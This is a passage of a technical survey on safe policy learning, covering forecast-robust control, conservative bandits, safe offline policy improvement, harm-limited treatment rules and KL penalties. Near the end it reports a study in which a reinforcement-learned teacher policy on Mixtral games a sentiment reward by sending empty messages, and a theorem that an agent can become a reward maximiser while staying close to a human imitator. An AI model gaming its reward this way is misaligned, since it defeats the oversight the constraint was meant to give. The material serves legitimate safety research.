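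Li's experiments test this situation. A simulated robot followed a curved path for 200 steps. Its forecasts were perfect in the first and last thirds, but in the middle third an attacker added large errors on two of every five steps. A controller that relied fully on the forecasts became unstable. The weight in LAC dropped almost to zero during the attack, and LAC had the lowest total cost of the four controllers, which included the default and the earlier tuning method. LAC also had smaller cost spikes on a simulated nonlinear robot arm. Both systems are small, and in both the controller receives the exact disturbances after they occur. A real boat's controller would have to estimate the current from noisy position readings.

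### Why the best consistency and the best robustness conflict

In the ski-rental problem, the skier has to decide whether to rent or buy before finding out whether the advice was right. Suppose buying costs as much as 100 days' rent, and a forecast predicts a long season. Buying on the first day is optimal if the forecast is right, but it costs 100 times the optimum if the season lasts only one day.

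A more cautious skier rents for 50 days and then buys. If the season is long, this costs 150 instead of 100, a ratio of 1.5. If the season ends just after the purchase, it costs 150 instead of 50, a ratio of 3. Renting for only 10 days improves the first ratio to 1.1 and worsens the second to 11. In general, renting until the total rent reaches a fraction λ of the purchase price, and then buying, gives a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ.

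Bad forecasts do less harm in control over a long run, because the controller can detect them before it has lost much. Li and colleagues prove that a simple threshold rule is optimal when forecasts are perfect, and that when they are bad its competitive ratio approaches the best that any controller without forecasts can guarantee. The rule follows the forecasts until their accumulated error passes a limit, then stops using them for the rest of the run.

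However, the proof needs an extremely small limit, so the rule permanently stops using the forecasts after one that is slightly wrong. The rule has perfect consistency and robustness but is useless with ordinary forecasts, which are neither perfect nor terrible. A bound for every value of ε, like the ones for the tuned weight, gives an engineer a better idea of what to expect.

The conflict between consistency and robustness returns when the learned policy supplies only an action, without a forecast the controller can check. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) executes the action closest to the learned one within a distance R of the default's action. This forbids large departures from the default, whereas a penalty on the difference between action probabilities only discourages them. If R is a fixed fraction w of the distance between the two actions, the executed action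 is again their weighted average, with weight w on the learned action. Its consistency is then 1 plus an amount proportional to 1 − w, and its robustness is the default's own ratio plus an amount proportional to w. Li and colleagues prove that this algorithm cannot do substantially better on both at once, though a different algorithm might.

The controller can avoid the problem when the learned policy also supplies its action values, Q^L, measured here as costs. The controller can check these predictions. After each step, it compares the old estimate of the remaining cost with the cost just incurred plus the new estimate. While the system follows the policy's advice, these differences add up to the amount by which the projected total exceeds the original estimate. For example, if the policy first predicted a total of 100, and after ten steps the system has incurred 30 and the policy predicts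 another 85, the overrun is 15.

The permitted distance R is the distance between the two actions minus the overrun times a multiplier. If the actions are 2 units apart and the multiplier is 0.1, an overrun of 15 reduces R to 0.5. With accurate values there is no overrun, so the learned policy's action can be used unchanged. Under assumptions about the costs and the default, the method has a consistency of 1, and its robustness approaches the default's own ratio as the run gets longer. These ratios compare expected costs, so a single run can be worse.

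A controller can also track its total cost. *Chasing Convex Functions with Long-term Constraints* (Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues, 2024) studies work with a deadline, such as computing jobs that can be moved to hours with cleaner electricity. Like *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, it measures consistency against the cost of the advice rather than the optimum. Before each decision, the algorithm adds the cost so far to the worst-case cost of finishing the job, and keeps the total within a set multiple of the advice's cost. The paper proves that the method gives the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness for this problem.

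### Budgets that hold while the policy is learning

A learned policy that is still training may give arbitrarily bad advice, so it makes more sense to measure the budget from the default. This budget has to hold while the learner is collecting data, unlike a guarantee computed from a fixed dataset.

The simplest case is the conservative bandit. In a bandit problem there are no states, and the learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. One option is the default, with a known average μ_D. After every number of choices t, the learner must satisfy

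total reward so far ≥ (1 − α)μ_D t,

where α is the permitted shortfall. Before each choice, it adds the worst plausible reward of the option it wants to try to a pessimistic estimate of its total so far. If the sum is too low, it picks the default.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the default earns 0.5, and the learner may give up at most a fraction α = 0.1 of the default's reward. The learner must then average at least 0.45. Each default choice exceeds that minimum by 0.05, while an untested option might earn nothing and fall short by 0.45, so nine default choices are enough to offset one trial.

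The constraint delays learning only temporarily. Once the learner is confident that an option earns more than 0.45, it no longer needs default choices to offset the possible loss from choosing that option. If the option's rewards average 0.7, about 24 trials are enough for 95% confidence. Offsetting the possible loss from those trials takes at most 216 default choices, each earning 0.2 less than the better option, so the constraint adds at most about 43 to the regret. Longer runs require somewhat higher confidence, but the added regret does not grow in proportion to time. Halving α roughly doubles the added regret.

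Conservative methods satisfy their constraint on average or with high probability, so it can still fail in a particular episode, especially an early one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, require more. In every round h of every episode, including the first,

J_h(π_C) ≤ (1 + λ)J_h(π_D) + hb.

J_h is the cost accumulated up to round h, and both sides of the inequality refer to the same random events. In one of the paper's examples, the default is a data centre's existing schedule, which keeps delays short. Delay is the cost, and the learner tries to earn reward by running jobs when electricity is cleaner. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.2, if the default's cost over the first 20 rounds would have been 100, the combined policy's cost may be at most 110 + 4 = 114.

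Nobody observes what the default would have cost, because the system took a different path. Yang and colleagues therefore limit how far the executed action can differ from the default's action in the current state. They calculate how much a one-unit difference can add to the total cost of the episode if the default acts from then on.

Suppose one unit of difference adds at most 2 to the cost immediately, at most 2 in the next round, and half as much in each round after that. The total is below 2 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 6. Suppose also that every round costs at least 4 under any policy. The allowance then grows by at least 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 = 0.6 per round. A simplified version of the test permits an action only if

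6 × (sum of all differences so far, including this one) ≤ 0.6h.

The table follows this budget for five rounds.

| Round | Allowance so far | Already committed | Largest permitted difference | Requested | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

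When the learned policy's action would exceed the budget, the system moves from the default towards that action only as far as the budget allows. The budget includes the later effects of each deviation from the default, so the system can return to the default in any round without breaking the constraint. The full test also uses the costs observed so far.

All this depends on the default being able to bring the system back to roughly the path it would have followed anyway. Yang and colleagues make three assumptions for this purpose:

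- A small change in the state or action causes at most a proportionate change in the cost and the next state, and engineers know the proportions.
- The default's action also changes at most in proportion to the state.
- If the default starts from two different states, a known function limits how far apart the two paths can be after any number of rounds.

The method is useful only if the limit on the distance between the paths shrinks quickly. If it never shrank, one unit of difference in the first round of a 100-round episode could add 2 to the cost of every round, or 200 in total. The permitted difference in that round would then fall from 0.1 to 0.003, and the learner could hardly depart from the default. The assumption of proportionate change fails if, for example, a server shuts down above a certain temperature, because a tiny difference in cooling can then have a large effect.

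Yang and colleagues measure regret in reward against the best policy with no cost constraint. Over K episodes it has two parts:

Reg(K) = K · (reward per episode lost to the constraint) + (reward lost while learning).

They show that the learned policy approaches the best performance possible under their test, so the loss from learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K. More learning does not remove the loss from the constraint. If the best policy that passes the test earns 2 units less per episode than the best unconstrained policy, the regret after 1,000 episodes includes 2,000 units from the constraint. Raising λ or b reduces this loss by allowing the system a higher cost than the default.

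## Changing the default only where the data support it

The learner in the data centre could still collect new data and return to the default whenever its budget ran low. A farm or hospital often has only a log of past decisions and must choose a new policy before trying it. Laroche and colleagues point out that the results of a crop rule or clinical treatment can take years to appear, so a bad update may stay in use for a long time. The usual requirement is therefore that the new policy perform at least as well as the default, except with a small, stated probability.

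### Testing the new policy against the default

The simplest safeguard is to test the finished policy. An analyst estimates the new policy's value from the log, calculates a lower confidence bound, and adopts the policy only if this bound exceeds the default's value. When the default's value is also uncertain, the standard test requires the new policy's lower bound to exceed the default's upper bound.

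This test can reject obvious improvements. Suppose a farmer has a new irrigation rule but doesn't know how well the soil holds water. The old rule yields 90 on poor soil and 110 on good soil, while the new rule yields 95 and 115. The new rule is better by 5 on either soil, but the test rejects it because its lowest yield, 95, is below the old rule's highest, 110. The old rule would fail the same test against itself, since 90 is also below 110.

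Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, avoid this by evaluating both policies in the same model. Among all models M consistent with the log, they take the one least favourable to the change, and they look for the policy π that does best against it:

max over π of min over M of [V^π(s_0) − V^D(s_0)], with both values calculated in M.

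The default scores zero, so the best score is never negative. If the true model is among those considered, the solution is at least as good as the default. On the farm, the new rule scores 5.

The solution may have to choose actions at random. Suppose one action improves on the default by 1 under model 1 and by 0 under model 2, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average improvement of 1/2 under either model.

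Petrik and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Even finding the least favourable model for one given policy is NP-hard, because the same model has to be bad for the new policy and good for the default. The problem becomes tractable if the analyst knows exactly where the default's actions lead, which their practical algorithm assumes. Laroche and colleagues object that if the default occasionally tries every action, this assumption leaves no uncertainty in the model. In that case the algorithm amounts to ordinary learning that treats its estimates as correct.

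### Copying the default where visits are few

Laroche and colleagues sidestep the hard problem by limiting which parts of the default can change. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), has five steps:

1. Count how often each action a appears in each state s in the log.
2. Choose a threshold N, and mark every state-action pair with fewer than N visits as rare.
3. For each rare pair, copy the default's probability π_D(a | s).
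4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to whichever well-tested action has the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the action values under the new policy, using a model estimated from the log, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

The table shows step 4 for one state, with a threshold of 10 visits.

| Action | Default's probability | Visits | Estimated value | New probability |
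|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.15 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

An ordinary learner would always choose D, based on two visits. SPIBB moves probability only from A to B, which raises the state's estimated value from 0.565 to 0.59. Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser version, which has no safety proof. It can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it, so it would have dropped D if D had looked bad after two visits.

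### Eight million visits

The proof builds on an earlier result for logs without rare pairs. If every pair has at least

N = (8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

visits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best policy in the estimated model falls short of the default by at most ζ. V_max is the largest possible return.

A small problem might have 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a maximum return of 1, a tolerance ζ of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05. The first factor is then 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so each state-action pair needs about 8.2 million visits. With 100 pairs, the log must contain at least 820 million decisions.

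SPIBB's own theorem allows some pairs to have fewer visits, since the new policy copies the default there. With probability at least 1 − δ, V^C(s_0) ≥ V^D(s_0) − ζ, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − G.

G is the improvement the estimated model predicts. Before G is subtracted, the same tolerance of 0.1 requires a threshold of about 33 million visits.

The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20 visits. At 20, the first term of ζ is 128 in a problem where no policy can earn more than 1, so the theorem does not limit the loss.

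Such small thresholds can still work because the formula covers a very unfavourable case. Its logarithm allows for errors in any combination of the 25 possible next states, but a move on a grid usually leads to at most four. Correcting for this only reduces the count to about 3.5 million, because most of the count comes from the other factor, which allows for errors in all pairs that have the same direction and accumulate over many steps. In practice many errors cancel, and a policy that copies the default for rare pairs relies less on poor estimates. At 10 or 20 visits, these are reasons to expect safety but not a guarantee, and someone has to tune the threshold.

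### What the 2019 experiments found

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a problem of this size, a five-by-five grid in which an agent tries to reach the opposite corner. The agent moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time. The default scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 logs, trained a policy on each, and measured the average result and the average over the worst 1% of runs.

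Ordinary learning beat the default on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from a very large log. The default took some actions so seldom that they appeared only once or twice in the log, and the learner chose them when those few outcomes happened to be good. A method that maximised the worst-case value, with no comparison to the default, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal. SPIBB was safe even in its worst 1% of runs, with a slight exception for the strict version on logs of ten trips with a low threshold.

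The benefit of SPIBB depends on how good the default is. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, ordinary learning did best and was safe when the default was poor, because a poor default was easy to beat. SPIBB was too cautious there when the logs were small. With a near-optimal default, only SPIBB avoided large losses in the worst runs.

Counting visits also requires states that recur, and a helicopter is never in exactly the same position at the same speed twice. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a sum of similarities to recorded states. Ordinary deep learning produced a policy much worse than the default. The SPIBB version did better than the default on average, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also did better in the worst 10% of runs. These results are good evidence for the method on simulated tasks, where researchers can calculate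 the true value of every policy. A farm with one log can't calculate those values, but it can hold back part of the log for a test.

### When the log never shows the alternative

A bail recommendation or a prescription is often a single decision, with no next state to plan for. In that case, the log only has to contain each person's recorded features x, the action and the outcome.

If the default is a fixed rule, this log contains only the actions that rule chooses. Suppose a clinic treats everyone with a risk score of 10 or more and nobody below. It will have no record of a treated patient with a score of 8, however many patients it sees. The visit count for every alternative to the default is zero, so SPIBB would keep the default everywhere.

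Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, fill the gap with an assumption about how outcomes vary. One option is to assume that the average outcome under each action changes by at most λ per point of score. If m(k) is the average outcome of treated patients with score k, the unknown average for treatment at score j lies between

max over k of [m(k) − λ|k − j|] and min over k of [m(k) + λ|k − j|],

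where k covers the scores at which the default treats. The clinic should change its rule only where the least favourable value in this range still beats the default.

For example, suppose 60% of treated patients recover at score 10, and 50% of untreated patients recover at every lower score. With λ = 2 percentage points, and using only the data at score 10, 56% to 64% of patients at score 8 would recover if treated, so the clinic can safely extend treatment to them. At score 4 the range is 48% to 72%, so the clinic keeps the default. The new rule treats everyone from score 6 upward. With λ = 5, it would extend treatment only to score 9.

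The result therefore depends heavily on λ, and nobody can check λ directly at scores where the clinic has never treated anyone. In a numerical example by Ben-Michael and colleagues, treatment helps everybody slightly and the default starts treatment at score 10. Their method extends treatment down to score 4 and gains 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for treating everyone. But they calculated the ranges with the true λ, which a real clinic would not know.

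Another option is to assume that the effects of different features add up. Suppose the clinic treats only patients who smoke and have high blood pressure. Among untreated patients, the recovery rate is 65% for those with neither feature, 60% for those who only smoke, and 55% for those who only have high blood pressure. If the effects add up, 50% of patients with both features would recover untreated. If only 45% of them recover with treatment, the clinic should stop treating them. The same assumption can't justify treating any other group, because the log includes treated patients from only one of the four groups.

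With a finite log, Ben-Michael and colleagues widen the ranges to allow for sampling error. If the assumption holds, then with probability at least 1 − α − δ the new policy's shortfall against the default is at most

8C·R_n + 14C·√(log(1/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of cases, C is the largest utility of any outcome, α is the chance that the widened ranges are wrong, and R_n measures how easily the candidate policies can fit random noise. The guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes. With 1,891 cases, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the second term alone is 0.56. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 235,000 cases.

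### Pre-trial risk scores in Dane County

The figure of 1,891 cases comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues' application to a set of risk scores for arrestees in Dane County, Wisconsin. One score is a warning flag for violent crime. Its rule adds points for a current violent offence, a pending charge and earlier convictions, and raises the flag at four points. The scores inform a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature, and a judge decides.

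A field experiment randomised whether the judge saw the scores, but not the scores themselves. Everyone with four points was flagged, so the experiment, like the clinic's log, had a gap in its data: it included no one with four points and no flag.

The result depended on how heavily the analyst weighted new violent crimes, which occurred in 109 of the cases. When the weight was low enough, the method could safely classify some arrestees as lower risk, but when it was high, the method kept the existing rule. For the bail recommendation, the data were too noisy to justify any change. A county that wants a better recommendation would therefore need more informative data, such as cases in which the rule varies.

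### When the range of the effect includes zero

Estimates from a log can be biased even if the log contains both actions. Suppose doctors gave a drug mostly to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how they looked. Treated patients would recover more often even if the drug did nothing.

In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that such hidden factors change any patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor Λ from the odds predicted from the records. If the predicted chance of treatment is 50% and Λ is 2, the true chance lies between 33% and 67%. From Λ and the log, they calculate the lowest and highest possible average effects, τ⁻(x) and τ⁺(x), for patients with recorded features x.

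The policy that maximises the worst-case improvement keeps the default whenever the range includes zero. If the default is no treatment, the policy treats only when τ⁻(x) > 0, and if the default is treatment, it stops treatment only when τ⁺(x) < 0.

This cautious rule leaves the patient untreated if the effect is known only to lie between −1 and +4. Jin and colleagues contrast it with an earlier rule by Pu and Zhang, which treats in this case because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Pu and Zhang's rule will often do better, but it isn't guaranteed to do at least as well as the default.

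Maximising the worst-case outcome also differs from maximising the worst-case improvement over the default. Suppose 40% to 70% of patients would recover with treatment and 35% to 80% without. The worst case is better with treatment, 40% against 35%. But treatment could lower the recovery rate by as much as 40 points, so a hospital that does not currently treat these patients, and wants to do no worse than it does now, should not start.

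Jin and colleagues applied their method to a large US study of job training. A method that ignored hidden factors recommended training for nearly everyone. As they allowed for stronger hidden factors, their method narrowed the recommendation to people with more education but lower past earnings. To choose Λ, they suggest leaving out each recorded feature in turn and measuring how much the predicted odds change. That is a sensible starting point, but an unrecorded factor could be stronger than any recorded one.

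More data shrinks only the part of the range that comes from sampling noise. To shrink the part that comes from hidden factors or untried actions, an organisation has to record more about each decision or make some decisions at random.

### Leaving uncertain cases to the default

When both actions are common in the log and the records include everything that influenced the choice, noise is the main remaining problem. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, let the learned policy abstain in cases that the data don't settle. They start from a class of candidate policies, such as small decision trees, and proceed as follows:

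1. On half the training data, find the candidate with the highest estimated value, along with all candidates that score nearly as well.
2. Turn each near-equal candidate into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the top one.
3. On the other half, pick the best of these policies, valuing each abstention as a random choice plus a small bonus p.
4. Let the default act wherever the chosen policy abstains.
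5. On separate test data, adopt the combined policy only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement over the default is above zero.

They repeat this for several increasing values of p and adopt the first policy that passes. If none passes, they keep the default in every case. The test applies to the difference between the two policies, so it avoids the problem on the farm.

Abstaining makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the default is no treatment, and treatment adds 0.2 to the outcome for a fifth of patients and does nothing for the rest. Each patient whose treatment changes contributes noise with a standard deviation of 1. Trying five bonuses with a total error rate of 5% means testing each at 1%. With 1,000 test patients, a typical estimate of the gain is 0.04 whether the policy treats everyone or only the fifth who benefit. The lower bound is about −0.03 for treating everyone,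 which fails the test, and about +0.007 for treating only that fifth, which passes.

In simulations by Sawarni and colleagues, the method adopted a policy worse than the default in at most 5% of runs, as intended. With 1,000 or more records, it found an improvement more often than the comparison methods did, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method that tested one policy without abstention did better.

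They also prove that the shortfall against the best candidate shrinks roughly like 1/n, where n is the number of records, rather than the usual 1/√n. This faster rate holds when the bonus is counted as real value, which is fair only if the default beats a coin toss by p in the cases it receives.

### Knowing that a better policy exists

If no policy passes the test, the organisation may still want to know whether collecting more data is worthwhile. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) shows that detecting that an improvement is possible can take less data than finding one.

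A study might compare one treated patient with one untreated patient for each of a million patient types. If the treatment helped no type, we would expect at most 500,000 comparisons to favour it, with a standard deviation of about 500. If 502,500 favour it, that is five standard deviations above 500,000, so some types almost certainly benefit.

The hospital still doesn't know which types benefit. Perhaps 10,000 do, and the comparison favours treatment for 7,500 of them. The other 495,000 favourable comparisons are due to chance. A policy that treated every type with a favourable comparison would treat 66 types wrongly for each one it treated correctly. The hospital has good reason to run a larger trial, but should keep its default until then.

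In the family of problems that Bastani and colleagues construct, one record per type and treatment is enough to detect an improvement once there are enough types. The number needed to find a better policy grows at least as fast as a small power of the number of types. The exponent is below 1/16, so a million types raise this lower bound by a factor of less than 2.4. The true requirement could grow much faster, because the proof sets no upper limit on it.

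The proof also covers only methods that treat types in order of their estimated effect relative to the noise in that estimate. A method that pooled similar types might need less data. "Better" here means better than both treating everyone and treating nobody, so the result doesn't directly apply to a more detailed default.

### Average gains and individual harm

All these methods compare averages. Suppose that, compared with the default, a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The average gain is positive, so with enough data the new policy passes any test of the average, even though it leaves 40% of the group worse off.

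Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use this example to motivate a limit on individual harm. Their default is no treatment, and each outcome is either a success (Y = 1) or a failure (Y = 0). Let Y(π) be a person's outcome under the new policy and Y(0) the outcome without treatment. The guarantee is

Pr(Y(π) < Y(0)) ≤ α.

If nothing in the records separates the 60% from the 40%, a limit of α = 10% allows the policy to treat only a quarter of the group.

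No experiment can measure this kind of harm directly, because each person is either treated or untreated. The table shows two groups with the same trial results, in which 60% of treated people and 40% of untreated people recover.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover only if treated | 60% | 20% |
| Recover only if untreated | 40% | 0% |
| Recover either way | 0% | 40% |
| Recover in neither case | 0% | 40% |

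Treatment harms 40% of the first group and nobody in the second. Since trial data can't distinguish the groups, Jin and Egami guard against the worse possibility. In general, the share harmed can be as large as the smaller of the failure rate with treatment and the success rate without it.

Their method first trains a model on part of a randomised trial. The model ranks people by their expected gain relative to their possible harm. A second part of the trial serves as calibration data, in which the method marks a person as possibly harmed if they failed with treatment or succeeded without it. For each type of person, it uses records from whichever arm of the trial gives the tighter limit on harm. It then calculates for a new person

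p = (1 + number of possibly harmed records ranked at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration records),

and treats the person only if p ≤ α. With 999 calibration records and α = 2.5%, at most 24 possibly harmed records may rank as high as the new person.

To prove the guarantee, Jin and Egami compare p with an ideal p that uses each person's true harm and so can't be calculated. The new person comes from the same population as the calibration records, so the ideal p is at or below α with probability at most α. Everyone the treatment would harm also counts as possibly harmed, whichever arm of the trial they were in, so for a new person who would be harmed, the real p is at least as large as the ideal p. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any ranking model, though a poor model reduces the benefit.

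The limit α applies to the whole population, not just to those who receive treatment. If a policy treats only 5% of people, it can harm half of them and still meet a limit of 2.5%. Because every outcome is a success or a failure, the overall success rate can fall by at most α. If outcomes varied in size, a limit on the share of people harmed would not restrict how much each person loses.

Jin and Egami applied the method to a trial in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed, while the control group had a neutral conversation. Success meant a belief score below 50 out of 100 after the conversation. The table shows estimates under a harm limit of 2.5% for 667 participants whose records were not used in training or calibration.

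| Policy | People treated | Estimated harm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Jin and Egami's method | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

The method kept most of the benefit while leaving 62 people untreated. The harm estimates are conservative upper bounds, and those for the method and for treating everyone have standard errors of about one percentage point. The trial therefore doesn't firmly establish that treating everyone would exceed the harm limit.

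The limit also applies only to the average over the whole population, so all the harm could fall on one part of it. Jin and Egami suggest calibrating separately within each group that needs protection, which leaves fewer records for each calculation.

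## Staying close to human behaviour and asking for help

Copying the default where records are thin works when designers can use a log to identify those states. But a policy that acts for long enough will also reach states that nobody recorded or thought of. Designers can protect against mistakes in such states by penalising the learned policy for behaving unlike the default, or by letting it ask a mentor, meaning a person or trusted policy that shows what it would do.

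### Measuring the distance from the default

The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In a given state, measured in nats, it is

KL(π_C ‖ π_D) = Σ_a π_C(a) ln[π_C(a) / π_D(a)].

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the combined policy always takes an action that the default takes with probability q, the divergence is ln(1/q), which is 0.69 nats for q = 1/2 and 4.6 nats for q = 1/100. If the default never takes the action, the divergence is infinite.

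The order of the two policies in the divergence matters. KL(π_C ‖ π_D) is large when the combined policy does things that the default seldom does, but small when it merely stops doing things that the default often does. If a driver turns left half the time and right half the time, a machine that only turns left has a divergence of just 0.69 nats from that driver. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, identifies this as a weakness of the penalty. In its experiments, penalising divergence from the best model so far did not keep training both stable and improving, and a very strong penalty discouraged good and bad changes alike.

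Suppose a single decision earns reward r(a), and the learner pays β for each nat of divergence. It then maximises

J(π) = Σ_a π(a)r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π_D).

The best policy multiplies each of the default's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

π*(a) = π_D(a)e^{r(a)/β} / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(a) = β ln[π*(a)/π_D(a)] + β ln Z. Putting this into J leaves

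J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as a Bayesian update in which the default is the prior and the reward serves as the evidence.

The table applies the formula to three actions.

| Action | Reward | Default | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
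|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 73.5% | 19.5% |
| B | 2 | 9.9% | 22.0% | 15.9% |
| C | 5 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 64.6% |

If C earns 5 only because the reward omits some harm, halving the penalty weight raises the probability of that harm from 4.5% to 65%. A larger error in the reward would have the same effect at the original weight. A designer who doesn't know how wrong the reward might be can instead limit the divergence directly.

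### What a limit on divergence allows

Let q be the probability of some event under the default and p its probability under the combined policy. Whatever else the combined policy does, its divergence is at least

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Setting this equal to the limit gives the highest p that the limit allows. If an event has a one-in-a-million probability under the default, even a limit of 0.01 nat allows p to reach about 0.16%, which is 1,600 times the default's rate. A limit of 1 nat allows about 9.5%, and a limit of 10 nats allows 76%.

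A limit on the divergence at each step can still allow a large divergence over a long episode, because the episode's divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at its steps. At 0.01 nat per step, the total reaches 10 nats after 1,000 steps. With that much divergence, the learned policy could always do something that the default does in only one episode out of 22,000.

The protection is strongest for things the default never does, because any finite limit keeps their probability at zero. A limit on total variation, which measures how much probability has moved from some outcomes to others, does not keep them at zero. If it allows 1% of the probability to move, an event that never happens under the default can happen 1% of the time.

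### When the default is an imitation of people

All of this assumes that we can calculate π_D. When the default is human behaviour, designers usually substitute a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this makes the protection unreliable.

A learned policy can have a small divergence from an imitator of human behaviour and still have a large divergence from human behaviour itself, even when KL(human ‖ imitator) is small. Training the imitator reduces KL(human ‖ imitator), which is large when the imitator gives a low probability to something people do, but barely increases when it gives a small probability to something people never do. Suppose people never take action X, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. KL(human ‖ imitator) can then be as low as 0.01 nat. A learned policy that always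 takes X has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from human behaviour.

In a new situation, an imitator lacks the data to rule out much human behaviour, so it reasonably gives whatever it can't rule out a probability above zero. A learned policy can then search the remaining behaviours for the one that earns the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives each one a prior weight of 2^−(length of its program in bits). They show that after an event that has never happened before, such as the calendar reaching a new decade, there is a policy that earns almost the highest possible reward under the agent's own model of the world while staying within a fixed divergence of the imitator.

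The proof pairs every hypothesis about people with a second one that agrees with it until E happens and then searches for a policy with near-maximal reward. The second one's program is Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the first one's. E has never happened, so both have predicted every record equally well, and the data have not changed this ratio. The imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^−Δ to people switching to reward maximisation after E. A policy that does switch diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of its lifetime.

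Δ covers the code for the search, the reward function, the description of E and one further number. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be about 690 nats. Over a conversation of 256 steps, that is 2.7 nats per step, and a designer could easily set a tighter limit. Over ten million steps, it is 0.00007 nats per step, and an agent held to a limit below that could do little except imitate. The theorem therefore matters most for agents that run for a long time.

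More training data helps very little. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and it matters only because more of the simple events will already have occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

### A teacher who learns to say nothing

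No computer can run the idealised imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The learned policy wrote a teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A second model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Mixtral was also the default. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the policy had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

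With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with nothing, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each time. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so keeping it up used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the policy used most of its budget on the same strategy and carried it out less reliably. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty messages were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

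Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats, had a teacher who kept answering with silence. They did not count such conversations, but if they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from the model of that behaviour. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching above that of the 10-nat policies in 85% of comparisons and above that of the 20-nat policies in 89%.

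The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can find a simple, un-humanlike behaviour that an imitator doesn't rule out. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general, because silence would be simple whether or not it was near-optimal. The reward was also crude, and the experiment produced only a bad teacher.

### Using the lowest plausible probability

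The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two hypotheses about a driver at a junction remain:

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Go | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Reverse | 0% | 10% | 0% |

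The last column adds up to 90%, and the system asks a person in the remaining 10% of cases. If the true description of the driver is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the driver does. It follows that

KL(π_C ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π_C ‖ human),

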